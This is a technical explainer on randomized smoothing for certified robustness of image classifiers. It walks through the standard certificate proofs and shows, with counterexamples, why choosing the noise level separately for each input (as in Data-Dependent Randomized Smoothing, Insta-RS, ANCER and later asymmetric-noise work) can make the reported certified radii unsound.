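# Randomized smoothing with input-dependent noise: why its certificates can fail and how they are repaired

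## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and why vary the noise between inputs?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the input. An attacker can usually make a neural network misclassify a picture by adding an adversarial perturbation, a change too small for a person to notice. Many early defences were supported only by experiments, and stronger attacks broke most of those. A certified defence gives each input x a certified radius, a distance within which no change to x can alter the prediction.

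Distance here means the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f, usually a neural network. Given an input x, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the class that f returns most often. In symbols, g(x) is the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε has the distribution N(0, σ²I). The standard deviation σ is the noise level, though many papers call it the variance, which is strictly σ². The noise drowns out small deliberate perturbations because it is far larger than they are. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures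 in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28. The certified radius, which is the perturbation length the guarantee covers, is around 1.

### The standard certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which the later work builds. Lecuyer and colleagues, and after them Li and colleagues, had already proved smaller radii for the same construction. Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability p_A, and the runner-up class B with probability p_B. Then g returns A at every point closer to x than

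R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. The usual choice is p_B = 1 − p_A, the most pessimistic value, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 when p_A = 0.99 and 0.42 when p_A = 0.8.

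The method doesn't depend on the internal structure of f, so it scales. In 2019 no other certified defence had worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen and colleagues reported that their best smoothed classifier correctly classified 49% of the test photographs with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

When they introduce σ, Cohen and colleagues remark that it "does not change with the input x". Both proofs of the radius depend on this condition.

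### Two proofs, and where each needs a single σ

Cohen and colleagues argue from the worst case. Suppose there are two classes and an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. We know only that the base classifier f returns A with probability at least p_A under noise centred at x. Among all base classifiers that fit this description, they consider the one that returns A least often under noise centred at x + δ. If even that one returns A more than half the time, g still returns A at x + δ.

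The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of hypothesis testing, identifies this worst-case classifier. It has a budget: it may assign class B to a set of points with total probability 1 − p_A under the original noise. It does the most damage by spending the budget on the points z that are most likely under the shifted noise relative to the original noise. For two Gaussians with the same σ, the logarithm of that likelihood ratio is

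(2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / (2σ²).

Only the component of z along δ matters, so the worst-case classifier separates the classes with a hyperplane perpendicular to δ and assigns A to the half-space on the near side. Under the shifted noise, this half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius is tight because, beyond it, the half-space classifier is a valid f that fits the observed p_A and for which g changes its prediction.

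The certificate relies on the common σ in the likelihood ratio of the Gaussians centred at x and x + δ. The ‖z‖² terms in the ratio's logarithm cancel only because both have the same factor 1/(2σ²). If the noise levels at x and x + δ differ, these terms remain and the worst-case classifier is no longer a half-space, as Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) point out.

The second proof comes from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). Fix one class and write p(x) for the probability that f returns it on noisy copies of x. Noise blurs f, so p cannot jump between neighbouring points. Bounding the slope of p itself gives a poor certificate, because with σ = 1 the radius never exceeds ½√(π/2), about 0.63, however close p_A is to 1. Salman and colleagues get a better certificate by first applying Φ⁻¹ to p. They prove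 that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most their distance divided by σ.

To see why, take σ = 1. The slope of p in a direction u is the average of f(x + X)(X·u) over the noise X, where f counts as 1 when it returns the class and 0 otherwise. For a given value of p, this average is largest when f returns the class exactly where X·u is large, which is a half-space again. This largest slope equals the standard normal density at Φ⁻¹(p). Applying Φ⁻¹ to p divides the slope by that same density, so the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is at most 1.

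Moving the input by δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. B can overtake A only if these two changes together close the gap between the two values, which requires ‖δ‖ to be at least the certified radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This proof uses the same σ everywhere to define p. The function p is f blurred by one Gaussian, and the Lipschitz bound compares the values of p at two points. If the noise at x + δ has a different σ, the probability there is a value of a different function, so the bound does not apply to it. Both arguments require σ to be the same at x and at every point within the radius, but σ can vary farther away.

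### What the sampling covers, and the ceiling it imposes

For a neural network nobody can compute p_A exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies of x and takes the most frequent class as its guess for A. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, because reusing the first 100 would tend to overestimate p_A. It counts how often f returns A on the fresh copies and converts the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A that holds with probability 1 − α. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns A and the radius; otherwise it abstains. In experimental results, p_A means this lower bound.

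The failure probability α, usually 0.001, limits the chance for each input that sampling error yields a class and radius for which g is not robust. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. α covers only sampling error. A certificate is sound if its claim is true of the deployed classifier, up to the stated failure probability. If that classifier violates a premise of the theorem, no number of samples will make the certificate sound.

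Even with fixed noise, the theorem's guarantee for g differs slightly from what a deployed system provides. The system approximates g by sampling and abstains when the class counts are too close. An attacker inside the radius cannot change g's prediction, but can sometimes bring the class probabilities close enough together that the system abstains.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If f returns A on all n noisy copies, the best lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), since any smaller p_A would produce that result with probability below α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. So R is at most about 3.81σ, even if f returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Raising this limit takes many more samples. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 4σ needs roughly 10⁵ samples, but the exact figure is nearer 218,000,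 and 5σ needs about 24 million. Their procedure took 110 seconds per ImageNet image at 100,000 samples, so 5σ would take more than seven hours per image.

A linear classifier shows that the ceiling is an artifact of sampling. Cohen and colleagues prove that when f separates two classes with a flat boundary, g equals f for every σ, and the formula with exact probabilities gives the true distance to the boundary. With 100,000 samples, though, a point at distance 2 from the boundary gets its full radius only if σ is at least about 0.52. At σ = 0.25, the procedure cannot certify a radius above 0.95.

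### Why one noise level does not suit every input

More noise raises the ceiling, but f then has to recognise noisier images and gets more of them wrong. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Better training helps at every noise level. Salman and colleagues trained f on attacks against g and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%, but they found the same trade-off in σ.

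Newer base classifiers have it too. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested a pretrained design in which a diffusion model removes the noise from the image and a large image classifier then labels it. The table gives its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is the percentage of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Each certificate used 10,000 samples.

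| Noise level | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 1.75 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 28.58 | 11.22 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 19.34 | 10.30 | 7.32 | 2.15 |

With 10,000 samples, the ceiling on the certified radius is about 3.2σ, or 0.80, 1.60 and 3.20 for the three rows, and the zeros in each row begin where its ceiling predicts. Súkeník and colleagues call these sudden drops "certified accuracy waterfalls". No single σ is best at every radius, so choosing one means accepting poor certified accuracy at some radii. The smallest noise level, σ = 0.25, is best at radius 0.5, σ = 0.50 is best from 0.75 to 1.5, and σ = 1.00 is best only after the other two have reached their ceilings. At r = 0, accuracy with σ = 1.00 is nearly 39 points lower than with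 σ = 0.25.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in the average radii of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained at seven noise levels. Among correctly classified images, the mean certified radius rose from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. But the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, peaked at about 0.5 for σ between 0.5 and 1.0 and fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.00.

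The accuracy loss is also very uneven between classes. In those experiments, accuracy ranged from 67.8% for the worst class to 93.4% for the best at σ = 0.12, and from 20.8% to 72.8% at σ = 1.00. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the class regions. Suppose the region where f returns some class is a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions. Gaussian noise moves an input a distance of about σ√d, so once σ√d is well above ρ, most noisy copies fall outside the ball even when they start from its centre. They prove that for two classes, the smoothed classifier never returns that class when σ > ρ√(2/d). If the region is bounded but has another shape, the smallest ball containing it still shrinks under smoothing once σ is large enough. Classes with compact regions therefore lose inputs to classes whose regions are more spread out.

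They calculate that, for images with pixels between 0 and 1, a class whose region lies wholly within the volume the training images span cannot be certified at all once σ reaches 0.708, whatever the dimension. Real classifiers avoid this extreme case. The design in the table certifies 32% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 1.0, so its class regions must reach well outside that volume. Training on noisy images pushes the compact regions outwards. When Mohapatra and colleagues applied smoothing with σ = 0.5 to CIFAR-10 networks that had not been trained on noisy images, accuracy fell to zero for more than three quarters of the classes. But noisy training only partly compensates. Averaging over 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one narrowed the gap between classes a little, and 50 copies made it worse.

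The ceiling is a reason for more noise and the other two problems are reasons for less, but they affect different inputs. The radius at x is σ times Φ⁻¹(p_A), and raising σ usually lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A). If x lies deep inside its class region, f returns A on practically every noisy copy, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) stays at its maximum of 3.81 and the radius grows in proportion to σ. If x lies near a boundary, p_A falls fast as σ rises, and a large σ may change the prediction to the wrong class. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with three points that f classifies correctly. Under one shared σ, the first gets a smaller radius than it could have, the second loses confidence, and the third is misclassified.

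Input-dependent smoothing replaces the single noise level of randomized smoothing with a non-constant noise function σ(x), which assigns a noise level to every possible input. On two-dimensional toy data, Súkeník and colleagues compared a constant σ = 0.6 with a noise function that averages 0.6. The varying noise recovered some misclassified points near the boundary and removed the waterfall. Two dimensions is an easy setting, but real images also need different noise levels. For every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, Sun and colleagues looked for the σ that gives the largest certified radius, using the same pretrained base classifier, and report that this optimum "varies substantially across samples".

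The best σ depends on both the image and the base classifier f, so a different classifier would give a different spread. The plotted radii are fixed-noise certificates, computed at x as if σ(x) applied throughout the surrounding ball. When σ varies with the input, the attacker's altered copy may get a different σ, and neither proof covers that case.

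## Why does choosing the noise separately for each input break the guarantee?

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to a classifier g_s that smooths every input with the same noise level s. It does not cover a deployed classifier whose noise level σ(x) varies with the input.

A fixed-noise certificate starts with the noise level s = σ(x) chosen for the input x and an estimate of p_A at that level. By the theorem, g_s returns A at every point closer to x than sΦ⁻¹(p_A). The deployed classifier therefore returns A at all of those points if it also uses s there.

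Only the last sentence is wrong. The deployed classifier agrees with g_s at x, and it agrees with g_s at x′ if σ(x′) also equals s. If σ(x′) differs from s, the theorem does not constrain the deployed prediction there.

This mistake is easy to miss in a benchmark, because the classifier is run only on test images and never on their attacked neighbours. Each test image gets its own s and a radius that holds for g_s, the classifier that uses that same s on every input. Since s differs between images, the reported radii apply to many different classifiers, none of which is the deployed one.

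### A counterexample on the line

The following example, with an invented classifier on the real line, shows that the proof's conclusion can be false, not just unproven. Let f return B on the interval (0.4, 0.6) and A everywhere else. All the probabilities are exact, so there is no sampling error.

At x = 0, where σ(0) = 1, a noisy copy lands in the interval with probability Φ(0.6) − Φ(0.4), about 0.070. So p_A is about 0.930, and the fixed-noise certificate is Φ⁻¹(0.930), or about 1.47. This certificate is correct, and even conservative, for g₁, the classifier smoothed with σ = 1 everywhere. g₁ returns A at every real number, because even from the middle of the interval only 8% of noisy copies stay inside it.

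Suppose x′ = 0.5 and σ(0.5) = 0.05. The interval extends two standard deviations to either side of x′, so B has probability 0.954 and the deployed classifier returns B. The prediction has changed at a distance of 0.5 from 0, although the certified radius at 0 is 1.47. Any σ(0.5) below about 0.148 also makes the classifier return B.

This noise function was chosen to break the guarantee. A defender could hope that a sensible rule for setting σ would never give such different noise levels to two inputs this close together.

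### How the published rule picks σ

Alfarra and colleagues start from a shared noise level σ₀, the one they used to train f. They note the class c that the smoothed classifier returns at σ₀, and then look for the σ that maximises

R(σ) = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_c(σ)) − Φ⁻¹(q(σ))),

where p_c(σ) is the probability of c at noise level σ and q(σ) is the probability of its strongest rival. This is the standard radius, treated as a function of σ.

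No formula gives the σ that maximizes R, so the method searches for it by gradient ascent. Each step draws standard normal noise, scales it by the current σ, adds it to x and runs f on the result. It then estimates R and the slope of R from the outputs, and moves σ by 10⁻⁴ times that slope. Most of the experiments use a single noisy copy per step, and the reported timings are for 900 steps per CIFAR-10 image and 400 per ImageNet image. After the ascent, the usual procedure computes the radius at the final σ from 100,000 samples. For one image the ascent moved σ from 0.5 down to 0.368, and for another from 0.25 up to 0.423.

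We apply the rule to the classifier on the line, using exact probabilities instead of samples. We set σ₀ = 0.12, one of the three starting levels in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

At 0 the starting class is A, and the certified radius R increases with σ at every noise level. More noise spreads the copies so widely that few of them land in the short interval, and R also has σ as a factor. Because R has no maximum, σ keeps rising past 1 until the optimization steps run out.

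At 0.5, the starting class is B, with probability 0.595. Less noise keeps more of the noisy copies inside the interval, so the ascent lowers σ. The appendix code caps each probability at 0.98 during the search, and with that cap σ settles at about 0.043.

The table stops the ascent at 0 when σ reaches 1. The last column gives the sound radius for g_s with s = 0.12.

| Input | Class | Final σ | Fixed-noise certificate | Distance at which the prediction really changes | Certificate at σ = 0.12 |
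|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.0 | 1.47 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.029 |

So the rule produces the bad pair of noise levels by itself, and both certificates are false. The certificate at 0 overstates the true distance by a factor of 3.5, and the one at 0.5 overstates it by about 10%.

Class c is the top class at σ₀, so R(σ₀) is positive. The maximum of R is at least as large, so c is still the top class at the chosen σ. Alfarra and colleagues explicitly aim for the predictions at σ₀ and at the chosen σ to be identical for all x. The deployed classifier is then the same function as the fixed-noise classifier at σ₀, and choosing σ for each input changes only the reported radii. The theorem certifies that function out to the radius computed at σ₀, and searching for a better σ does not justify a larger one. In the illustration, more steps of ascent at 0 raise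 the reported radius without limit, while the true distance stays at 0.42.

The illustration tests the rule fairly, but it doesn't match the conditions of the experiments. At a step size of 10⁻⁴, climbing from 0.12 to 1 takes about 8,500 steps, far more than 900. Starting from σ₀ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier still returns A at 0.5, so the conflict would need a wider interval. The algorithm as printed also doesn't hold c fixed. It uses the top class at each step, so a noisy estimate can switch the search to another class. If that happens, the deployed classifier may differ from the one at σ₀, and then this argument gives it no certificate.

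### The papers that reported such radii

Three preprints posted between December 2020 and July 2021 proposed choosing σ for each test input and reported the resulting radii as certificates. The earliest was the first version of *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*. According to Súkeník and colleagues, it ran the gradient ascent described above, used the standard procedure to compute the radius at the final σ, and claimed strong improvements over the leading fixed-noise methods.

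*Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) makes the disputed claim that the guarantee "remains valid on customized noise level", and presents the radius with σ_i in place of σ as a direct result of the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. The paper's notation for the smoothed classifier, g(f, x_i, σ_i), makes this step look natural because the noise level is just one more argument. The theorem covers changes to x_i while σ_i stays fixed. In deployment, though, σ_i comes from a search that starts from the input, so an attacker who changes the input can change σ_i as well.

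Their search steps through 16 candidate noise levels from 0.25 to 1.0 instead of using gradient ascent. At each level, it averages f's outputs over 500 noisy copies of the input to compute an approximate radius. It continues while the radius grows, stops when the radius falls, and repeats this from several starting points. Chen and colleagues reported the following changes on 500 test images per dataset, using classifiers trained by other groups. Zhai and colleagues, in the second row, train f to maximise the certified radius directly.

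| Dataset and base classifier | Accuracy (%), one σ | Accuracy (%), σ per input | ACR, one σ | ACR, σ per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues | 66.8 | 57.6 | 0.555 | 0.634 |
| CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues | 45.0 | 46.4 | 0.793 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues | 46.4 | 47.5 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues | 44 | 32 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| ImageNet, Salman and colleagues | 40 | 39 | 1.003 | 1.056 |

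The gains in ACR on these existing classifiers range from 3% to 14%. They got much larger gains by also training f with a separate noise level for each training image. On CIFAR-10, their best classifier reached 70.1% accuracy and an ACR of 1.087. The ACR depends on the disputed step, but the accuracy doesn't, since it only counts correct answers on unattacked images.

The two large drops in accuracy, 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet, occur because the search maximises the radius of the top class without access to the true label. A wrong class can have a large radius at high noise, so the search can select a noise level at which the prediction is wrong.

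Chen and colleagues show some awareness of this difficulty when they describe a concurrent paper by Wang and colleagues, which divides the input space into regions so that a clean image and its attacked copy get the same noise level. They object that the scheme needs access to the clean test images, which they consider unrealistic. They don't say what prevents the two images from getting different noise levels in their own method.

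The third preprint, *ANCER*, extends the per-input search to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. It is by Eiras and colleagues, a group that overlaps heavily with Alfarra and colleagues. Súkeník and colleagues reject its results for the same reason as those of the other two preprints.

### The criticism, and what became of the claims

In 2022, Súkeník and colleagues called the results of Chen and colleagues "scientifically invalid" and said the methodology of all three preprints was not valid. They supported this with a counterexample and an argument about images.

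Their counterexample in the plane uses a classifier f that returns class 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 outside it. The point to certify is (50, 0). The certified radius R rises with σ over the whole range they plot, up to σ = 100, so a search over σ with enough steps reports a radius well past 50. The certified ball then contains the origin, where a search that starts from σ = 0.25 keeps the noise small and the smoothed classifier returns class 1 instead of the certified class 0. They concede that the example is "a bit 'extreme'". The one-dimensional version has the same structure with smaller distances.

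For images, they rely on their own theorem about how much two noise levels may differ. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99, if σ at x′ is more than about 4% below σ at x, then p_A and the two noise levels are not enough to certify x′, however close it is to x. On ImageNet the margin is about half a percent. They doubt that the gradient ascent stays within such margins throughout a certified ball. The noise level it reaches depends on the starting level, the step size, the number of steps and the random noise in every step, and with one noisy copy per step the slope estimates are very rough. Two runs on the same image can end at different noise levels.

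The search in *Insta-RS* has a further problem because it picks noise levels from a grid of 16 candidates. Even the closest two, 0.97 and 1.0, differ by about 3%, so on ImageNet, if the noise level changes by one grid step anywhere in the ball, that point can't be certified. Súkeník and colleagues also suspected that Chen and colleagues had computed radii from raw averages instead of lower confidence bounds. They called this a serious mistake if true, but couldn't tell from the text whether it was.

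Some of their objections concern the quality of the search and would stand even if the certificates were sound. As σ grows, one class usually comes to fill most of the space that the noise reaches, and R then grows without bound. Most inputs therefore have no σ that maximizes R, and the number of steps determines where the search stops. At the centre of the disc, a search that starts with too much noise finds that class 0 is the most likely and keeps raising σ, so it ends with a wrong answer and a very large radius. The cap of 0.98 on the lower bound for p_A also biases the search towards larger σ. The bound can come much closer to 1, but the search treats all values above 0.98 as equal and so undervalues small noise levels.

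Two of the three preprints changed afterwards. Chen and colleagues withdrew *Insta-RS* in September 2021, six months after posting it. In their withdrawal notice, they announced a complete rewrite with new proofs but didn't mention soundness, so the reason for the withdrawal remains unclear.

In the later version of their paper, Alfarra and colleagues say that the standard procedure cannot certify their classifier directly, because σ is not constant within the certified region. They add a memory of past inputs to force later answers to agree with earlier ones. Súkeník and colleagues mention this revision in a remark, so their counterexample applies to the original method and not to the one with memory. Others defend the original radii by holding the noise level fixed around the clean input.

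### Unproved on images, or false?

On the line and in the plane, the certificates are false. For image classifiers the evidence is weaker.

The theorem about the 4% margin is a worst-case result. If σ drops by more than that between x and x′, some base classifier has the observed p_A at x but a different prediction at x′, though the trained network needn't be that classifier. Súkeník and colleagues write that when such a drop occurs, the radius "surely is not a valid certified radius". That is right if "valid" means provable from p_A and the noise levels, but it doesn't imply that the ball contains an adversarial example. They also argue that large drops are likely, but they don't measure σ at neighbouring points or show an image whose prediction changes.

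As a by-product of using their memory, Alfarra and colleagues checked whether the certified balls of any two test inputs with different predictions overlapped. They found no overlap in any of their experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the check with uniform noise and certificates in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, and again found none.

This check had almost no chance of failing. Alfarra and colleagues themselves suggest that images in these datasets lie very far apart compared with the certified radii, which are at most about 4σ with σ no larger than 1. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that one could assign a radius of 4 or 5 to every CIFAR-10 test image, without any justification, and probably still see no overlaps. An attacker would pick a point inside the ball around an image, and the check did not cover such points.

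One way to test a certificate is to search within the reported radius of an image for a point x′ that the deployed classifier, using σ(x′), assigns to another class. This may be fairly easy for the rule of Alfarra and colleagues. If the rule keeps the class predicted at σ₀, a violation is an adversarial example for the fixed-noise classifier at σ₀ that lies within the reported radius. Salman and colleagues already used attacks on smoothed classifiers for training. Neither Alfarra and colleagues nor Súkeník and colleagues report using one to test the certificates, so their papers neither prove nor refute the original image certificates. A failed attack wouldn't prove them either, since a certificate must also cover untried attacks.

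## Is it enough to fix the noise around the unperturbed input?

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of fixed-noise certificates in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. They choose the noise once, for the unperturbed input x, and use it for every perturbed version of x. The noise is then the same throughout the certified region, so the usual proof applies. But a deployed system receives only the perturbed input, so it may have no way to choose the noise for x.

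### The argument for fixing the noise

The noise in this method is asymmetric, meaning each pixel has its own noise level, and it needn't be centred on zero. A small neural network, the noise generator, takes the image x as input and outputs a noise level σ(x) and an offset μ(x) for each pixel. The base classifier f then classifies copies of the form x + σ(x)ε + μ(x), where ε is standard noise and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label.

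Hong and colleagues criticise earlier methods that choose noise for each input, including the search in *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021). They write the noise in those methods as μ(x, δ) and σ(x, δ), functions of the clean input x and the perturbation δ. They object that x and x + δ then get different noise. They accept that a memory of past inputs can restore the guarantee, though with worse performance.

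Their own noise, they write, depends "solely on the clean input x", and they state a soundness theorem for it. Suppose f returns class A on the noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Let R be the radius that the standard theorem gives for these two probabilities under the unscaled noise ε. Then the smoothed classifier returns A at x + δ whenever

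‖δ / σ(x)‖ ≤ R,

where the division is pixel by pixel. In the l2 norm this region is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise. The largest ball inside it has radius R times the smallest entry of σ(x). The offset μ(x) doesn't appear in the bound.

The proof uses a change of variables. It holds σ and μ at their values for x and defines a new base classifier f′(z) = f(x + μ + σ(z − x)). f′ gets the same votes under standard noise around x as f gets under the asymmetric noise. Moving the input of f′ by δ/σ has the same effect as moving the original input by δ, so applying the standard theorem to f′ gives the ellipsoid. The transformation in the printed proof mistakenly sends x to σx + μ instead of x + μ. The appendix includes the missing term in the proof of a more general theorem, and the soundness theorem is true with that correction.

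Hong and colleagues also argue that randomized smoothing "inherently depends on the clean input" because p_A and the radius come from noisy copies of x. They write that their method constructs a region that "conceptually ensures robustness" for x and does not actually inject noise into perturbed inputs.

### Which classifier the theorem covers

In the proof, the prediction at x + δ is the majority vote over f(x + δ + σ(x)ε + μ(x)). Computing this vote requires both the perturbed input x + δ and the clean input x. The theorem shows that g_x, the classifier that applies the noise chosen for x to every input, returns A throughout the ellipsoid.

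The prediction algorithm of Hong and colleagues runs a different classifier from the one the theorem covers. It takes only the image to be classified and generates the noise from it. Given an attacked copy x′, it uses σ(x′) and μ(x′), so the theorem does not cover its answer. Two of the same authors also generate the noise anew for each prediction in an earlier paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022).

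The criticism of *ANCER* therefore applies to this method too. *ANCER* optimises its noise for the image it receives, and the noise generator also takes the received image as its input. If an attacker has changed that image to x + δ, both methods compute their noise from x + δ, because a defender can't observe δ separately. Writing σ(x, δ) for one method and σ(x) for the other suggests a difference that the algorithms don't have.

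The argument about dependence on the clean input conflates the certificate with the classifier. In standard randomized smoothing, the radius depends on x but the classifier g doesn't, so a system can run g on x′ without knowing x. Súkeník and colleagues require the same of input-dependent smoothing. Their smoothed classifier uses σ(x₁) at every point x₁, and a certified radius at x must guarantee that this classifier assigns the same class to x and every x₁ within the radius.

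Eiras and colleagues had already written that each classifier with frozen noise settings is robust, but that certification of the overall classifier, which chooses its settings for each input, is "not necessarily sound", so they add a memory. Hong and colleagues claim that fixing the noise after observing the clean input makes the memory unnecessary. But the memory is there for inputs that arrive later. A single certification run never needed it, since it uses one noise setting throughout.

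### What the system knows at prediction time

To recover the settings for x from any x′ in the certified region, a system needs a rule that returns the same settings throughout that region, which makes the noise locally constant. Sun and colleagues take this approach. Their system recomputes the noise level from the input it receives, certifies a radius within which that level cannot change, and reports the smaller of that radius and the fixed-noise radius.

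Without local constancy, the correct answer can depend on whether the input was attacked, which the system cannot observe. In the earlier example on the line, the fixed-noise certificates require the answer A at 0.5 if that input is an attacked copy of 0 and B if it is unperturbed, but the system has to give the same answer in both cases.

Whether a fixed-noise certificate is sound therefore depends on where the noise settings come from at prediction time. Hong and colleagues propose three ways to choose the noise. Their pattern-wise noise follows a hand-made formula, with less noise at the centre of the image and more at the borders. For dataset-wise noise, the generator takes a constant as input instead of an image, so after training it produces the same pair of maps for every image. For certification-wise noise, the generator takes each image as input.

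| Source of the settings at prediction time | Noise applied to x′ | Is the fixed-noise certificate sound? | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system recomputes them from x′ | The noise for x′ | Not without a further proof about how the noise varies | Certification-wise, as published |
| A trusted party computes them from x, then stores or sends them | The noise for x | Yes, if the attacker cannot alter or swap the settings | Certification-wise, with an added channel or store |
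| The designer sets them once for the whole dataset | The same noise as for every input | Yes | Pattern-wise and dataset-wise |

Hong and colleagues are right that the pattern-wise and dataset-wise schemes raise no soundness problem. Their noise settings are part of the classifier, like the weights of f, so an attacker who changes the image cannot change them.

A trusted party could make the certification-wise scheme sound as well, but this is rarely practical. For a CIFAR-10 image, the two maps contain 6,144 numbers, twice as many as the image. A party that can deliver them intact could deliver the original image or its class instead. If the aim is only to detect tampering, a cryptographic signature on the image is enough. A trusted party makes more sense when images change without tampering, for example through recompression, which would invalidate a signature. It also suits methods with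 a single noise level per image, because only one number needs protection.

Fixing the noise around the unperturbed input offers no protection against physical attacks. If someone puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera captures it, there is no clean image from which to compute the noise settings.

If the settings are stored, the system must also match x′ to the right stored input. If each image arrives with a reliable identifier, such as the serial number of a part on a production line, the system can use it to look up the settings. Otherwise it has to find the match from x′ alone.

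### How the offset can inflate the certificate

The offset μ(x) can make a fixed-noise certificate far too large even when the noise level is the same everywhere. In an invented example on the real line, f returns A for negative numbers and B for all others. The noise level σ is 1 for every input, and the generator outputs an offset of −10 for negative inputs and +10 for the rest.

At x = −0.1 the noisy copies are centred at −10.1, and nearly all of them are negative. With exact probabilities the fixed-noise certificate is 10.1, which is correct for g_x, the classifier that subtracts 10 from every input before voting. But the deployed classifier adds 10 to the input 0.1 and returns B. Its prediction changes at a distance of 0.1, so the certificate is about 100 times too large.

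In this example the deployed classifier gives the same answers as f, so the offset has not made it more robust. Without the offset, the certificate at −0.1 would be 0.1, which is the true distance. The generator has in effect already classified the clean input, and the certificate assumes that an attacker cannot interfere with that step.

The trained generators may do something similar. Hong and Hong introduced the offset to move an image towards the centre of its class. They trained the generator and f together to predict the correct label, with a penalty on large offsets. Hong and colleagues print a loss function without such a penalty, but they limit the range of the generator's outputs. They observe that the certification-wise generator produces large offsets to compensate for high noise levels, and that the object in the picture remains recognisable in the noise.

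Their results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10 they report 65% certified accuracy at radius 2.25, against 23% for the best earlier method in their comparison. With 100,000 samples, a radius of 2.25 requires a noise level of at least 0.59 on every pixel. The pretrained design that Sun and colleagues tested classified only 73% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at σ = 0.5, even with no radius required. The two schemes that are sound as published gain much less. Hong and colleagues report that dataset-wise noise modestly improves certified accuracy measured by radius, while pattern-wise noise improves it slightly on some data and lowers it on CIFAR-10. Dataset-wise noise can also have an offset, but the offset is the same for every image, so it carries no information about the class.

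This evidence is indirect. Hong and colleagues don't report certification-wise results without the offset, so the paper doesn't show how much the offset contributes to the gain. They also don't attack the deployed classifier within the reported radii. Such an attack would have to target the noise generator as well as f.

### The best reply, and what the certificate can still do

The best defense of fixing the noise around the unperturbed input rests on ordinary practice. Researchers compute certificates on clean test images, and the defender in a standard evaluation doesn't know the clean version of an attacked image either. Hong and Hong write that smoothing generally serves to certify clean images, so that the prediction stays correct if someone perturbs them afterwards. On this view, the theorem is a true statement about x, and handling images of unknown origin is a separate problem.

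That is a fair reading of the theorem, but it doesn't support the comparison with standard certificates. Unlike a standard certificate, this one doesn't guarantee the prediction of the program that later classifies x′, so putting both radii in one table wrongly treats them as the same kind of guarantee.

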